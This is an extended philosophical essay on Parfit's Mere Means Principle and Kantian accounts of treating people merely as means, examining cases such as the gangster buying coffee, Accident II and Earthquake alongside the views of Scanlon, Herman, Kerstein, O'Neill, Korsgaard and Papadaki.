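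Audi's definition has the same trouble with people who care a little. It applies only to people with *no* non-instrumental concern, so it apparently excludes Kerstein's false promiser too, and it might exclude a slave-owner with one kind impulse. It also doesn't settle the case of the bandits, who observed a constraint, because the word "typically" leaves open whether someone who observes one can still treat a person merely as a means.

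Audi also wanted to explain the phrase without evaluative terms, but Walden doubts that he succeeds. When Audi describes someone who treats another solely but not merely as a means, he mentions "normal friendly desires" that could easily come to the surface, and Walden presumes that only friendly desires count, not dastardly ones. A torturer who wants information may also take an interest in his victim's pain for its own sake. If any non-instrumental interest were enough, he would not be treating his victim merely as a means. To avoid that result, we have to say which concerns and constraints are the right ones. Walden remarks that they will include justice and truthfulness, but not the house rules of the "Club de Sade". Parfit's reference to *relevant* moral beliefs needs the same sort of judgement. Otherwise, a bandit could escape the principle by following any rule he sincerely thought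 was moral.

### Sarkar on well-being

Husain Sarkar, who also offers counterexamples to the Rough Definition, objects to the prominence it gives to well-being, which he thinks is important in Parfit's theory but not in Kant's. Parfit wants to show that Kantian premises lead to a form of consequentialism, the view that what is right ultimately depends on how well things go. According to Schofield's *Kant and Parfit*, a review of Sarkar's 2018 book of the same title, Sarkar argues throughout the book that Parfit repeatedly builds consequentialist assumptions into those premises and then derives them as conclusions.

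This seems too hasty as an objection to the definition itself, because Parfit mentions people's moral claims as well as their well-being, and a claim need not be about welfare. The bandits' rule concerned how much of someone's property they were allowed to take, and Parfit counted it as a moral constraint without asking whether it made anyone better off. The objection is stronger once Parfit uses rational consent to decide when moral concern is sufficient. On Sarkar's reading, facts about human happiness and welfare then determine what people have sufficient reason to accept, and their actual choices no longer matter.

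Sarkar also thinks that Parfit leaves the wrongness of acts unexplained. The Rough Definition describes an attitude, and someone can have that attitude while doing something that isn't wrong, such as paying for a cup of coffee. If the attitude doesn't make an act wrong, something else must, and Sarkar fears that Parfit will appeal to well-being again. Parfit did appeal to harm in 2002, when he argued that using people without their consent is wrong if it harms them unnecessarily or out of proportion to the good it achieves.

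## Can someone treat another merely as a means and still act rightly?

Parfit thinks so. His main example is a gangster who regards most other people as mere means and would injure them whenever that benefited him. This man buys a cup of coffee. He would steal from the coffee seller if it were worth the trouble, just as he would smash a vending machine, but paying is easier. By the Rough Definition he treats her merely as a means, because he uses her and regards her as a mere tool. Yet he has only done what every other customer does. Parfit concludes that the gangster has the wrong attitude to the seller but does not act wrongly.

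If Parfit is right, the 2011 Mere Means Principle is false as it stands. The example also threatens the weaker, pro tanto version, on which there is always some moral reason against treating a person merely as a means. If there were such a reason against buying the coffee, it would be slightly better, other things being equal, for the gangster to go without. But the seller would lose a sale, and he would think no better of her. It is hard to find even a slight moral reason against his buying it.

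Kant says that someone who intends to make a lying promise wants to make use of another human being merely as a means. Parfit suggests that we could say the same about someone who intends to *keep* a promise for self-interested reasons. Both people would then be treating someone merely as a means, but only the liar would be acting wrongly, so this could not be what makes the lie wrong.

A Kantian can deny that the gangster and the promise-keeper both treat someone merely as a means. If "merely" depends on whether the other person could agree, then someone who receives exactly what he was promised has no complaint, and neither does the coffee seller, who is happy to sell. On that view, the two cases show that Parfit has defined "merely" badly, not that the principle is false. But definitions based on consent also face awkward cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein describes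 a victim who escapes from two muggers by shoving one into the other. The shoved mugger cannot avoid being used by refusing. If that is enough to make the use "mere", the victim acts wrongly, which few people would accept. Kerstein mentions a possible exemption for people who are preventing someone from being treated merely as a means, but thinks it would make the definition unwieldy.

### The rescuer and the fortune-hunter

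In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Parfit describes an egoist whose maxim is to do whatever is best for himself. He keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation, and he saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. The rescue is a harder case for the principle than the coffee, because the gangster could have gone without coffee and done nothing wrong, but the egoist ought to save the child. If using the child merely as a means made the rescue wrong, he would act wrongly whether he jumped in or stayed on the bank. He could avoid acting wrongly only by acquiring a better motive before the child drowned.

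Allan Gibbard uses a similar case to introduce the wider debate about motives. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, he imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only because it will bring good publicity. The tyrant does what is morally required, but not for the reasons that make it required.

Parfit's remaining example is less convincing. Someone marries a rich, elderly person to inherit the money, and never harms the spouse. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* objects that this description leaves out too much, because the marriage may well involve deception. If the elderly spouse believes that the other married for love, the fortune-hunter has to keep up a lie for years, and most people would call that wrong even if it did no harm. If instead both understand the arrangement, and the older one is glad to exchange an inheritance for company, the marriage is much more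 like the sale of the coffee. We cannot judge the act without knowing what the spouse believes, and the fortune-hunter's attitude does not tell us that.

Parfit explains these cases with Kant's own distinction between whether an act is right and whether it has moral worth. Kant's standard example is a shopkeeper who charges children the regular price out of self-interest. This act accords with duty but has no moral worth. Parfit says the same about the gangster. Because the gangster regards other people as mere means, his acts have no moral worth, but paying for coffee is still permissible.

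According to *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)*, the case of the gangster therefore concerns only moral worth, and gives Parfit no reason to distinguish between regarding people merely as means and treating them merely as means. This criticism doesn't address the difficulty, because if the gangster treats the seller merely as a means, and his only fault is that his act lacks moral worth, then people can treat others merely as means without acting wrongly. To save the principle, a critic has to deny either that the gangster treats her merely as a means or that he acts permissibly.

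### Adding harm

In 2002, Parfit tried to repair the principle by dividing it into two parts and adding a condition about harm. On this version, it is always wrong to regard someone merely as a means, but an act that treats someone merely as a means is wrong only if it also harms that person without their consent. The gangster's attitude toward other people is wrong, but buying the coffee is permissible because it doesn't harm the seller. Keeping a promise out of self-interest and rescuing the child are permissible for the same reason. Parfit thought that Kant would have accepted this version, although it expresses only part of Kant's view.

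Parfit then refuted it with a case he calls Accident II. A malfunctioning machine threatens the life of the gangster's child. The gangster can save the child only by bruising the leg of a stranger, Grey, without her consent, causing her mild, brief pain. Even some very strict views about harming people allow this. Judith Thomson, whom Parfit cites, holds that people have absolute rights not to be killed or seriously injured, however many lives this would save, but she thinks we may bruise someone's leg if only that will save a life.

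A decent father could therefore bruise Grey's leg. But the gangster regards Grey as a mere tool, so he would be harming her without her consent and treating her merely as a means. The 2002 principle implies that he must let his child die. Parfit thinks this is clearly false, and it is hard to disagree, since the child is not to blame for the father's attitude to strangers.

Parfit also rejects limiting the principle to self-interested acts, which would allow the gangster to save his child but not himself. On this version, it would be wrong for the gangster to save his own life by doing Grey even the slightest harm, though anyone else in his position could do so. People can lose some of their claims by how they behave, but the gangster would lose this one just for having the wrong view of Grey.

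The pro tanto version does better here than it did with the coffee. There is a reason not to bruise Grey's leg, and the child's life outweighs it. But that reason applies to the decent father as well. For the gangster's attitude to matter, it would have to add more weight, so that he needed a slightly better excuse than the decent father for causing the same bruise. If we gradually lowered the stakes from the child's life to the child's hand and then to a finger, we would reach a point where the decent father could still permissibly bruise Grey's leg but the gangster could not. Some people may accept that, but it would be odd from Grey's point of view, since her leg would hurt just as much in either case.

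Parfit concluded in 2002 that the Mere Means Principle should apply only to attitudes. For acts that harm people, he turned to what he called the Harm Principle, under which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless the act is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not too great, given how good the aim is. The two fathers then get the same verdict, but it depends entirely on necessity and proportion, and no longer on whether anyone treats Grey merely as a means.

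### The Third Mere Means Principle

In *On What Matters*, Parfit tries again to make the principle apply to acts. He had already extended it to people who come close to treating someone merely as a means, such as the slave-owner who lets his slaves rest. Under his Third Mere Means Principle, treating someone merely as a means, or coming close to doing so, is wrong "if our act will also be likely to harm this person".

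Besides adding the words about coming close, this version differs from the 2002 one in two ways. It requires only that harm be *likely*, which seems an improvement, because a researcher who secretly gives people a dangerous drug is still to blame if nobody happens to be hurt. But it also leaves out the phrase "without their consent", which makes it vulnerable to another counterexample.

Richard Yetter Chappell gives an example in *Parfit's Mere Means Principles*. Suppose it is right to do a mother a small harm, with her consent, because this will prevent a much greater harm to her child. Suppose also that the person who does it is an egoist who acts for the wrong reason and treats her merely as a means. He might, for example, be a surgeon who takes skin from her arm to treat her burned child and cares only about his fee. The operation hurts the mother, so the Third Mere Means Principle implies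 that the surgeon acts wrongly, although she agreed to it and any good surgeon would have done the same.

One could answer this case by restoring the missing phrase. The 2002 principle does not condemn the surgeon, because the mother consents. One could also take "harm" to mean harm on balance and say that the mother gains more from her child's recovery than she loses through a sore arm. Neither reply helps with Accident II, where Grey has not consented and gets nothing in return for her bruise. Parfit's own 2002 example therefore counts against his 2011 principle.

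Chappell calls the harm condition ad hoc, and *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (IV)* similarly objects that Parfit has not shown why anything further is needed once someone treats a person merely as a means. We also have a general reason to expect repairs of this kind to fail. Parfit keeps the condition about the agent's attitude and adds a condition about what the act does. If the added condition makes an act wrong by itself, as when the harm is unjustified, the attitude is irrelevant. If it does not, some justified acts will meet it, and the principle will imply that these acts are wrong when done by an agent with a terrible attitude. To defend the principle, one would have to argue that a terrible attitude can make an otherwise justified act wrong.

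### The Full Appreciation Principle

Under Chappell's alternative, the Full Appreciation Principle, an act is wrong if it is inconsistent with fully appreciating the other person as a rational being and an end. The agent need not actually have this appreciation. One natural way to apply the test is to ask whether someone who did have it could have done the same thing in the same circumstances.

On this test, the gangster acts permissibly, because someone who fully appreciated the coffee seller would also pay her. Such a person would also save the drowning child and, if the mother agreed, perform the operation. In Accident II, a father who saw Grey as an end in herself might hate having to hurt her, apologise and look after her leg, but he would presumably still save his child. No such person would keep slaves, even if he gave them a long rest at midday. The principle therefore gives plausible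 verdicts on all these cases and, unlike Parfit's 2002 conclusion, applies to acts.

It also leaves out the phrase "merely as a means" and covers people whom the agent does not use at all, such as the stranger in distress whom Kant's comfortable man ignores. That brings it closer to the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat people as ends. *The Permissibility of Deterrence*, a paper on the ethics of punishment, argues that this half is the important one. On its reading, the most plausible statement of the Formula of Humanity doesn't mention treating people merely as means, and Kantian ethics becomes basically an "objective" theory, like consequentialism.

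The vagueness that Chappell concedes is easy to miss in the cases above because most people already agree about what to do in them. The verdict on Accident II seems obvious because we think that saving a child's life justifies causing a bruise. Someone who believed that we may never hurt an innocent person without her consent would say that full appreciation of Grey rules out touching her leg, and nothing in the principle shows that this person is mistaken. Chappell accepts this too. Kantians can say that full appreciation forbids sacrificing one person for the benefit of others, but they must rely on their earlier theory to explain why it does.

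To give the intended verdicts, Chappell's principle also requires that we can describe an act without mentioning the agent's reason for it. Someone who fully appreciated the coffee seller would pay her, but their only reason would not be that stealing was too much trouble. If the reason counts as part of the act, the gangster, who pays for that reason alone, acts wrongly after all. Some philosophers deny that we can always separate what people do from why they do it.

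### Scanlon on reasons and permissibility

The best-known defence of this separation is Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Scanlon argues that a difference in aims does not explain why terrorists who aim at civilians seem to act wrongly in a way that pilots who bomb a military target do not, even if both kill the same number of civilians. Many people think it does. As Lillehammer (2010) explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon thinks that we confuse a question about the act with a question about the agent's thinking. When we deliberate, we ask whether we may do something, which for Scanlon depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. When we criticise someone's decision, we ask whether they took the right considerations into account in the right way. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, my selfishness is a fault in how I decided,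 but the act is normally wrong just because I had promised.

Scanlon also discusses a gangster, a Mafioso who occasionally pays for his meal because he feels like showing off, with no thought for what his host needs or is entitled to. Scanlon thinks the Mafioso acts permissibly, since he is required only to pay what he owes, not to show good will as well. His reasons affect the *meaning* of the act, which is the significance that his willingness to act for those reasons has for himself and others. His host may reasonably decide never to trust him.

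Scanlon allows some exceptions. An intention can matter because it helps predict what someone will do next, or because people present themselves as having reasons that they don't have. In one of his examples, which is very close to Parfit's fortune-hunter, someone pretends to care about a wealthy relative's health in order to benefit from the will. Scanlon thinks this is wrong because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people about our intentions or take advantage of their mistakes about them. This seems a better account of the inheritance case than Parfit's, because it explains why it matters whether the elderly spouse knows about the motive.

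Scanlon defends his view by arguing that we ask what is permissible in order to choose between alternatives, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. The egoist on the riverbank can choose whether to jump in, but he cannot simply decide to see the child's life as important in itself and then jump in for that reason. Scanlon infers that someone who does the right thing for the wrong reason does something permissible.

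Lillehammer finds this argument weak. Someone who thinks two aims are equally reasonable can apparently choose which to pursue. The argument may also imply that no act done as a means could be wrong. We normally choose our means the same way we adopt our ends, by judging what we have sufficient reason to do. If depending on such a judgement put our ends beyond choice, it would put our actions beyond choice too. Scanlon limits his claim to our *ultimate* reasons, but Lillehammer says Scanlon doesn't explain what this restriction means or why he makes it.

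Lillehammer also gives a counterexample, in which I tell your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and went out in the first round after the judges turned away in disgust. This is true, it would have come out anyway, and you would have admitted it if asked. I say it just to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks that this is wrong *because* of my reason, and that we can't treat the reason as a separate feature of the act, because it is what makes the act a humiliation. In a similar example, someone demands to see your papers only because he enjoys showing his power.

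These examples make it hard to believe that a person's reasons for acting affect permissibility only in the indirect ways that Scanlon allows. They are less useful against Parfit. The person who demands your papers has no good reason to trouble you, only his enjoyment of power. But the gangster owes the money, which is an excellent reason to pay even though he ignores it. The same is true of the egoist who saves the drowning child. A bad motive may make an act wrong when nothing else justifies the act, without making it wrong to pay a debt or save a life.

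### Kantian replies

Kant's formulas seem to be about maxims, so many Kantians are reluctant to set the agent's reasons aside. Kleingeld points out that Kant restates the Formula of Humanity as a limiting condition on every maxim. Oliver Sensen replies that the formula concerns observable actions, and that maxims matter, if at all, only between people who are close, such as friends and family. Kleingeld answers that an outward act can accord with duty even if the agent's maxim is impermissible. She also warns against saying that such a person "acts permissibly", because this could refer to the outward act, the maxim or both.

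This ambiguity explains some of the disagreement. Parfit and Kleingeld can agree that the egoist ought to rescue the child and that something is morally wrong with how he goes about it. Parfit finds the fault in the egoist's attitude, while Kleingeld finds it in his maxim.

Parfit argues against using maxims to decide whether acts are wrong. Many policies, he says, are wrong to act on in some cases but not in others. An egoist whose maxim is to do whatever is best for himself will steal when he can get away with it and pay his debts when he can't. If acting on a bad maxim were enough to make an act wrong, it would be wrong for him to pay his debts. Parfit therefore thinks that Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells us to act only on maxims that we could will everyone to act on, should not apply to maxims in the broad sense that includes policies.

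According to course notes from Pomona College, the philosopher Barbara Herman argued in 2015 that the gangster does act wrongly when he hands over the money, a conclusion Parfit finds absurd. She argues against what she calls the "acts-not-motives" view, on which bad motives count against agents but hardly ever make their actions wrong. She also answers Scanlon's argument about choice. If a motive such as anger or sympathy were just a feeling that came over us, we might have no control over it, but Herman thinks motives are products of reasoning. We can reason as we should, so we can have an obligation to do so.

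Herman's best case is a doctor in an emergency room who follows the rule of treating white patients first. On one shift, the patients with the worst injuries all happen to be white, so he treats everyone in the right order. Many people will want to say that he acts wrongly, not only that he is a bad man. In another of her cases, someone promises to be at a certain place, forgets the promise, and turns up anyway for an unrelated reason. In Scanlon's examples, by contrast, the acts seem right despite their motives. He imagines calling his grandfather only to stop his mother from nagging him, and saving a drowning man only to keep the man's estate from going to an enemy.

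The Pomona notes suggest a test. If what someone did was wrong, he should have done something else. Nobody thinks that the doctor should have left his patients untreated, or that the gangster should have walked off without paying. But Herman believes that they could have done something else. The gangster could presumably have paid *because he owed the money*, and the doctor could have put the same patients first because of their injuries. We therefore can't use the test to judge whether they acted wrongly until we decide whether doing the same thing for a better reason counts as doing something else.

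The doctor case is also weaker evidence for Herman than it first appears. Much of our alarm is about what he would have done if a badly injured black patient had arrived, and what he will do on his next shift. Scanlon can account for that, since he allows intentions to matter as predictions, and the hospital should remove the doctor whether or not he wrongs tonight's patients. To test Herman's view on its own, we would have to suppose that this is the last shift of the doctor's career and that no black patient could have reached the hospital that night. It is then much less clear that he wrongs the people he treats.

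If Herman is right, the gangster is not a counterexample, and Parfit didn't need to add a condition about harm. But then she has to explain what the drowning child's rescuer does wrong, since he saves the child, as he ought to. The natural answer is that he has two duties, to save the child and to do it for the right reason, and fulfills only the first. Parfit already holds that it is wrong to regard the child as a mere tool, so he could accept most of that answer, denying only that the rescuer's failure makes the rescue itself wrong.

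## Can the test be what the other person could agree to?

The gangster who pays for his coffee is a problem for Parfit's principle because Parfit defines "merely" by an attitude. Many Kantians look instead at the position of the person being used. For them, the lender in Kant's example differs from the coffee seller because the lender "cannot possibly" agree to what the false promisor is doing or share the promisor's end. But "cannot" has several meanings, and the test gives different results depending on which one we choose.

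### Could the other person share the end?

Two people share an end if both are trying to bring it about, or have at least chosen to try. On an end-sharing account, someone who uses you for an end you cannot share treats you merely as a means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kerstein begins with a reading he draws from the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, on which a lender *logically* cannot share the end of a borrower who falsely promises to repay. If the lender didn't expect the money back, it would be a gift, so he cannot make a loan while also aiming for the borrower to keep the money.

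The logical reading has trouble with robbery. Suppose a loiterer points a gun at a passer-by and demands $100. She had been planning to give this man $100, but she doesn't recognise him and hands over the money because of the gun. Such a coincidence would be extraordinary, but it is logically possible for a mugging victim to share the mugger's end in this way. The logical reading therefore fails to condemn one of the clearest cases of treating someone merely as a means.

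Even the false promise may pass this test. Kerstein imagines a lender who believes the borrower will repay him but would be delighted if she didn't, because the default would ruin her reputation. Lina Papadaki replied to Kerstein in 2016 that someone who really makes a loan must also want and hope for repayment. This is doubtful, since a pawnbroker can lend money on a watch while hoping the customer never comes back for it. And even if Papadaki is right about loans, her answer doesn't help with the mugging.

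Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, understands "cannot" differently, so that you cannot share my end if the way I act prevents you from choosing whether to contribute to it. The false promisor takes that choice away by hiding his end from the lender. The mugger takes it away with a gun, whatever his victim had planned to do with her money.

In Kerstein's counterexample, young men on their first mountain hike have no water late in the afternoon and are unsure of the way down. They see a hiker who parked his car near theirs and follow him to safety, keeping out of sight because they are embarrassed to need him. They use his knowledge of the mountain and prevent him from choosing whether to help. On Korsgaard's reading, they treat him merely as a means and act wrongly, which seems much too harsh.

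Papadaki suggests that preventing the choice matters only if the other person has a *right* to make it. The hiker presumably has no right to decide who walks down the mountain behind him, so the young men don't treat him merely as a means. This amendment gives the right verdict, but we now need to know what rights people have before we can tell who treats whom merely as a means. We would therefore have to learn what we owe each other some other way before we could apply Kant's principle.

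The most developed end-sharing account relies on a rule that Hill calls the hypothetical imperative. If you will an end, you must also will the necessary means in your power, or else give up the end. I can't rationally set out to buy a house now and also set out to give my niece the money that I know I need for the deposit. If I gave up buying the house, the gift would be rational. On Kerstein's account, you cannot share my end if pursuing it would conflict in this way with an end you already have, and you would be unwilling to give yours up even if you knew what my success would lead to.

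A lender who needs his money for the rent cannot, in this sense, share the false promisor's end of keeping it. Similarly, a healthy patient who plans to attend his daughter's wedding cannot share a surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs, unless he would give up the wedding and his life for the people who need his organs. He could share the surgeon's further aim of saving lives, but on this account only the end directly served by using someone counts.

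On this account, Kerstein's tennis player, who wants to finish first, also acts wrongly. Her opponent knows that her victory would be his defeat, and he won't give up trying to win. He can't share her end, because he would then be willing his own defeat while trying to win. So she treats him merely as a means by playing as well as she can. The same problem arises when a buyer haggles over a used car. The buyer wants to pay as little as possible, and the seller can't share that end while he is trying to get as much as possible.

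### A chance to refuse

O'Neill holds that we treat people merely as means if they cannot consent to our use of them, and that they can consent only if they could also prevent that use by refusing. The tennis player's opponent and the car dealer meet this condition, since the opponent could have stayed at home and the dealer can decline the offer. Kerstein gives the example of a repairman who lies about what is wrong with a refrigerator to get the customer to authorise an expensive repair. The customer agrees, but she has no chance to refuse what he is really doing because she doesn't know about it. A mugger's victim does know what is happening, but the mugger would take her wallet even if she refused.

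Korsgaard asks whether the other person could assent to my *way of acting*, and O'Neill asks whether they could agree to my *maxim*. Kleingeld argues that both tests fail. A radical altruist might agree to have their organs removed, so people can assent to this way of acting, and Korsgaard's test apparently doesn't condemn a surgeon who takes organs from someone who never agreed. O'Neill's test applies to everyone the act affects. If I let you drown because my maxim is never to help anyone, you surely can't agree to that maxim, but I am not using you.

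The objection about drowning is easy to meet by adding, as Kerstein does, that the agent must be using the other person. In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Samuel Kahn answers the objection about organs. He points out that for Korsgaard, an agent's maxim helps determine what the agent is doing. A surgeon who would stop if the patient refused is therefore performing a different action from one who would operate regardless. Korsgaard can condemn the second surgeon because the patient's refusal would make no difference to him.

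Kahn uses a similar point to defend O'Neill and Korsgaard against another of Kerstein's cases. I ask a cab driver to take me to the airport, not knowing that someone has hypnotised him into believing he cannot refuse any request I make. He has no real chance to refuse, so on a patient-focused account, based only on the situation of the person used, I treat him merely as a means. But O'Neill and Korsgaard have agent-focused accounts, based on the user's reasoning. If I would have found another cab had he objected, I left him the choice as far as I could know.

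Unconscious people have no chance to refuse either, so O'Neill's account seems to condemn the passer-by who gives CPR to the collapsed jogger, at least if he uses her. We could avoid this by requiring that the agent *made* the other person unable to consent, since the passer-by did not cause the jogger's collapse. But suppose one person drugs a man unconscious, and another, who had nothing to do with the drugging, finds him and sexually assaults him. The amended account fails to condemn the second assailant, because he did not make his victim unable to consent, but any acceptable version of Kant's principle must condemn him. It would not help to say that he removes his victim's choice by acting while the victim is unconscious, since the passer-by also acts while the jogger is unconscious.

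The amendment doesn't help with harmless deception, because the deceiver does take away the other person's chance to refuse. To keep your wife's birthday party a surprise, you lie to your sister-in-law about where you will be that afternoon, knowing she can't keep a secret. You use her to calm your wife's suspicions, and your lie gives her no chance to refuse.

In a case with higher stakes, which Parfit calls Deadly Knowledge, you ask me whether Grey committed a murder. He did, and unless I lie, you will come to believe it. You couldn't hide this belief from Grey, and he would murder you too. I can't ask for your consent to the lie, because then it wouldn't deceive you. But if I told you the truth and Grey killed you, you could reasonably complain that I should have lied.

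Parfit calls the obstacle to your consent "a merely technical problem". If you could erase particular memories, I could ask your permission to deceive you, you would give it, and you could then forget the conversation. He thinks it would be absurd to call a life-saving lie wrong just because you lack this ability. He makes the same argument about coercion. Before the discovery of anaesthetics, patients agreed in advance to let others hold them down during surgery. Most of us would also vote for a law that forces everyone, including ourselves, to pay taxes.

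Deadly Knowledge is a good counterexample to the claim that deception is always wrong, but less clearly one to O'Neill's account of treating someone merely as a means, because I lie for your own good, and some philosophers would deny that I use you at all. Kerstein discusses a variation in which it is more natural to say that I use you. You have witnessed a crime, and the criminal, Brown, will kill you unless he believes a certain lie. You couldn't lie to him convincingly, so I tell you the lie in order that you will believe it and pass it on to him. I use you as a messenger for your own good and give you no chance to refuse, but it still seems wrong to say that I treat you merely as a means.

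### Combining the two tests

In the cases of the witness and the birthday party, the person used cannot refuse but could share the end, while the tennis opponent could refuse to play but cannot share the end. In *Treating Others Merely as Means*, Kerstein therefore combined the two tests. On his hybrid account, an agent treats someone merely as a means if he uses that person and it is reasonable for him to believe that the person can neither consent to the use nor share the end. The lender, the mugging victim and the drugged man can do neither. The secretly followed hiker had no chance to refuse, but he could presumably share the young men's end of getting down alive, so they do not treat him merely as a means either.

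The reference to reasonable belief handles some of the stranger cases. The passer-by who had been planning to give the loiterer $100 could share his end, but the loiterer has no reason to think so when he points the gun at her. And it is reasonable for me to believe that my hypnotised driver can refuse.

The account also has an exception, which Kerstein states in full only in a note. It applies when the other person cannot share the agent's end because he is using someone, and he has no reasonable ground for believing that the person he is using can either consent or share the end he is pursuing. For example, a mugger cannot share his victim's aim of escaping with her wallet, but only because he is trying to rob her. If she shoves him into his accomplice to get away, she does not treat him merely as a means.

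The hybrid account handles these cases much better than either test alone, and without using moral terms such as "rights". But it gives only a sufficient condition for treating someone merely as a means, so it can never show that a use of someone falls outside that category. Suppose I take $50 from a friend's purse, without telling her, for a charity that I know she supports. I have good reason to think she would gladly give up whatever else she had planned for the money. She can share my end, so the hybrid account does not show that I treat her merely as a means, though she could fairly say that I should have asked. Kant, who condemns theft without exception, would surely object more strongly.

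In her reply to Kerstein, Papadaki proposes a different test, based on what the other person is rationally compelled to accept. She argues that reason compels all of us to have respect for humanity as an end. If you could refuse my use of you only by giving up that end, I do not treat you merely as a means. Suppose I grab a stranger's phone to call an ambulance. He ought to let me, so I do not treat him merely as a means even if he objects. On this test, the odd wishes of particular victims and lenders make no difference. But Kahn objects that the test explains Kant's prohibition in a circle. To know whether a refusal is compatible with respect for humanity, we have to know what such respect requires, and not using people merely as means is a large part of that.

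### Earthquake

Parfit thinks that O'Neill and Korsgaard made an earlier mistake in taking Kant to be concerned with people's opportunity to choose. If Kant means that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they cannot consent *because we have given them no chance to*, then he accepts what Parfit calls the Choice-Giving Principle, which says that it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. This principle is too permissive when we can't communicate with someone. We then neither give nor deny her a choice, so the principle allows us to do things to her that we know she would refuse. To cover such cases, Parfit considers the Veto Principle, which says that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they do not consent, or would not consent if they had the opportunity.

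Both principles are also far too strict. In Parfit's Earthquake case, slowly collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger, Black. Rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If they save Black without your consent, they do nothing wrong. I can also act without wrongdoing if I marry the person you love, advise a publisher against your book, or reach the last life-jacket before you do, all without your consent. According to *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* (2011), a blog post on the published chapter, the Choice-Giving Principle would even seem to require us to buy whatever anyone wants to sell us.

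When an act affects several people, the principles become impossible to obey. The rescuers cannot let both you and Black decide what they will do, and there may be nothing they could do that you would both agree to. In his London Review of Books review of *On What Matters*, Gibbard raises a similar difficulty for Kantians who say we may not sacrifice one person to save several because he couldn't consent. Gibbard asks whether the several consent to being left to die.

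These arguments are decisive against a general rule about how we should treat people. They matter less for a definition of "merely as a means", because neither the rescuers who save Black nor the person who takes the life-jacket uses you. O'Neill could therefore keep her account of *using* people and reject both principles. Parfit can apply the argument more broadly because he attaches Kant's remark about consent to the command to treat people as ends, which applies to everyone our acts affect.

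### What people could rationally agree to

Parfit observes that someone who says "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal" means that she has decisive reasons to refuse, not that she has had no opportunity to consent. He suggests reading Kant's "cannot possibly" in the same way, which leads him to the Rational Consent Principle, which condemns any treatment that a person could not rationally agree to. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* (2011) quotes a more careful wording from a later draft, in which we must imagine that the people we are treating know the relevant facts and that we have given them the power to choose how we treat them. Parfit calls this consent in the "act-affecting sense" because their answer would settle what we do.

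The principle's implications depend on what we have reason to choose. On one common view, nobody could rationally consent to an act that would be bad for them; on another, to an act that would leave them less able to fulfil their desires. If either view were true, you could not rationally agree to lose your leg and Black could not rationally agree to die, so anything the rescuers did would be wrong under the principle.

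Parfit rejects both views. He thinks our reasons come from facts about what is worth wanting or doing, whether or not we want it. If a splinter is hurting a child, that gives me a reason to pull it out. This is an *impartial* reason, which I would have whoever the child was. If he is my son, I also have a *partial* reason, which depends on his relation to me. We have partial reasons to care about ourselves too. We can compare partial and impartial reasons only very roughly, so when one act would be best for us or the people close to us, and another would be impartially better, we often have sufficient reason to do either. For example, Parfit thinks I could rationally choose either to save myself from an injury or to save a distant stranger's life, whether I stood to lose one finger or both legs.

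On this view of reasons, the principle gives a clear answer in Earthquake. You could rationally choose to keep your leg, because that would be much better for you. You could also rationally choose that the rescuers save Black, because losing a life is much worse than losing a leg. But Black could not rationally agree to die so that you keep your leg, at least if she is young and can expect a good life, because that would be worse both for her and impartially. Saving her life is therefore the only act you could both rationally consent to. The rescuers should do it even if you refuse, since the principle requires only that you *could* rationally agree.

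Robbery is harder for Parfit to explain. If a robber is much poorer than you, you might rationally want him to have your money. Parfit replies that you still couldn't rationally consent to his taking it without your consent. But this reply may bring back the Veto Principle. If people could never rationally consent to being treated in some way without their consent, then every act done to people without their consent is wrong, including saving Black when you object. Parfit credits this objection to Ingmar Persson. Parfit's reasoning is clearly right in some cases. A rapist, for example, cannot defend himself by saying that his victim could rationally have agreed to have sex with him.

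Parfit's solution is to ask whether people could rationally have given *unconditional* consent in advance, meaning consent that they could not withdraw if they changed their minds. People could seldom rationally give such consent to sex, because the nature of most sexual acts depends so much on whether the people involved consent at the time. But a patient facing surgery without anaesthetic could give it, knowing that pain would distort his judgement. You could give it in Earthquake too, especially if stopping halfway would be dangerous for the rescue. Changing your mind later would not make losing your leg significantly worse.

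*Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* explains that in the published book Parfit adds a Rights Principle, on which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. He gives less weight to refusals by people who don't understand the relevant facts or whose judgement is distorted, and more weight to what people agree to now than to what they agreed to earlier. Like Papadaki's amendment about the hiker, this raises the question of which choices people have a right to make.

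The Rational Consent Principle can also demand a great deal. Suppose the leg at stake in Earthquake belongs to the rescuer. The stranger could hardly consent to die so that the rescuer keeps his leg, so the rescuer seems to act wrongly if he saves it, though on Parfit's view of reasons he has sufficient reason to do so. Or suppose I could spend $200 on an evening out or give it to an aid agency that would save someone from blindness or death. That person could not rationally consent to my evening out, and next week the same will be true of somebody else. Parfit considers exempting us from burdens that are too great, but *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (IV)* objects that he doesn't make clear which burdens those are. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (II)* (2011), on an earlier draft, questions why Parfit's discussion reached this issue, since Kant's false promise has little to do with how much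 we should give up for strangers.

### Is this what Kant meant?

Parfit admits that one fact favours O'Neill and Korsgaard. Kant mentions consent while discussing a deception, and people usually can't consent to a deception because they don't know about it, not because they have decisive reasons to refuse. Against them, Parfit points out that victims of robbery usually know what is happening. He also relies on Kant's remark that other people must be able to "contain" the end of our action. If Kant wanted us to let people choose how we treat them, Parfit argues, he would not have needed to ask whether they could share our aims.

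Kleingeld replies that the words "cannot possibly" do not specify what kind of impossibility Kant means, so they support Parfit's reading no more than they support several others. She adds in her 2024 reply to critics that people who could not possibly consent also do not *actually* consent, so the phrase is compatible with her own account. Kant also never argues that we may kill, steal or make false promises as long as the victim could rationally agree.

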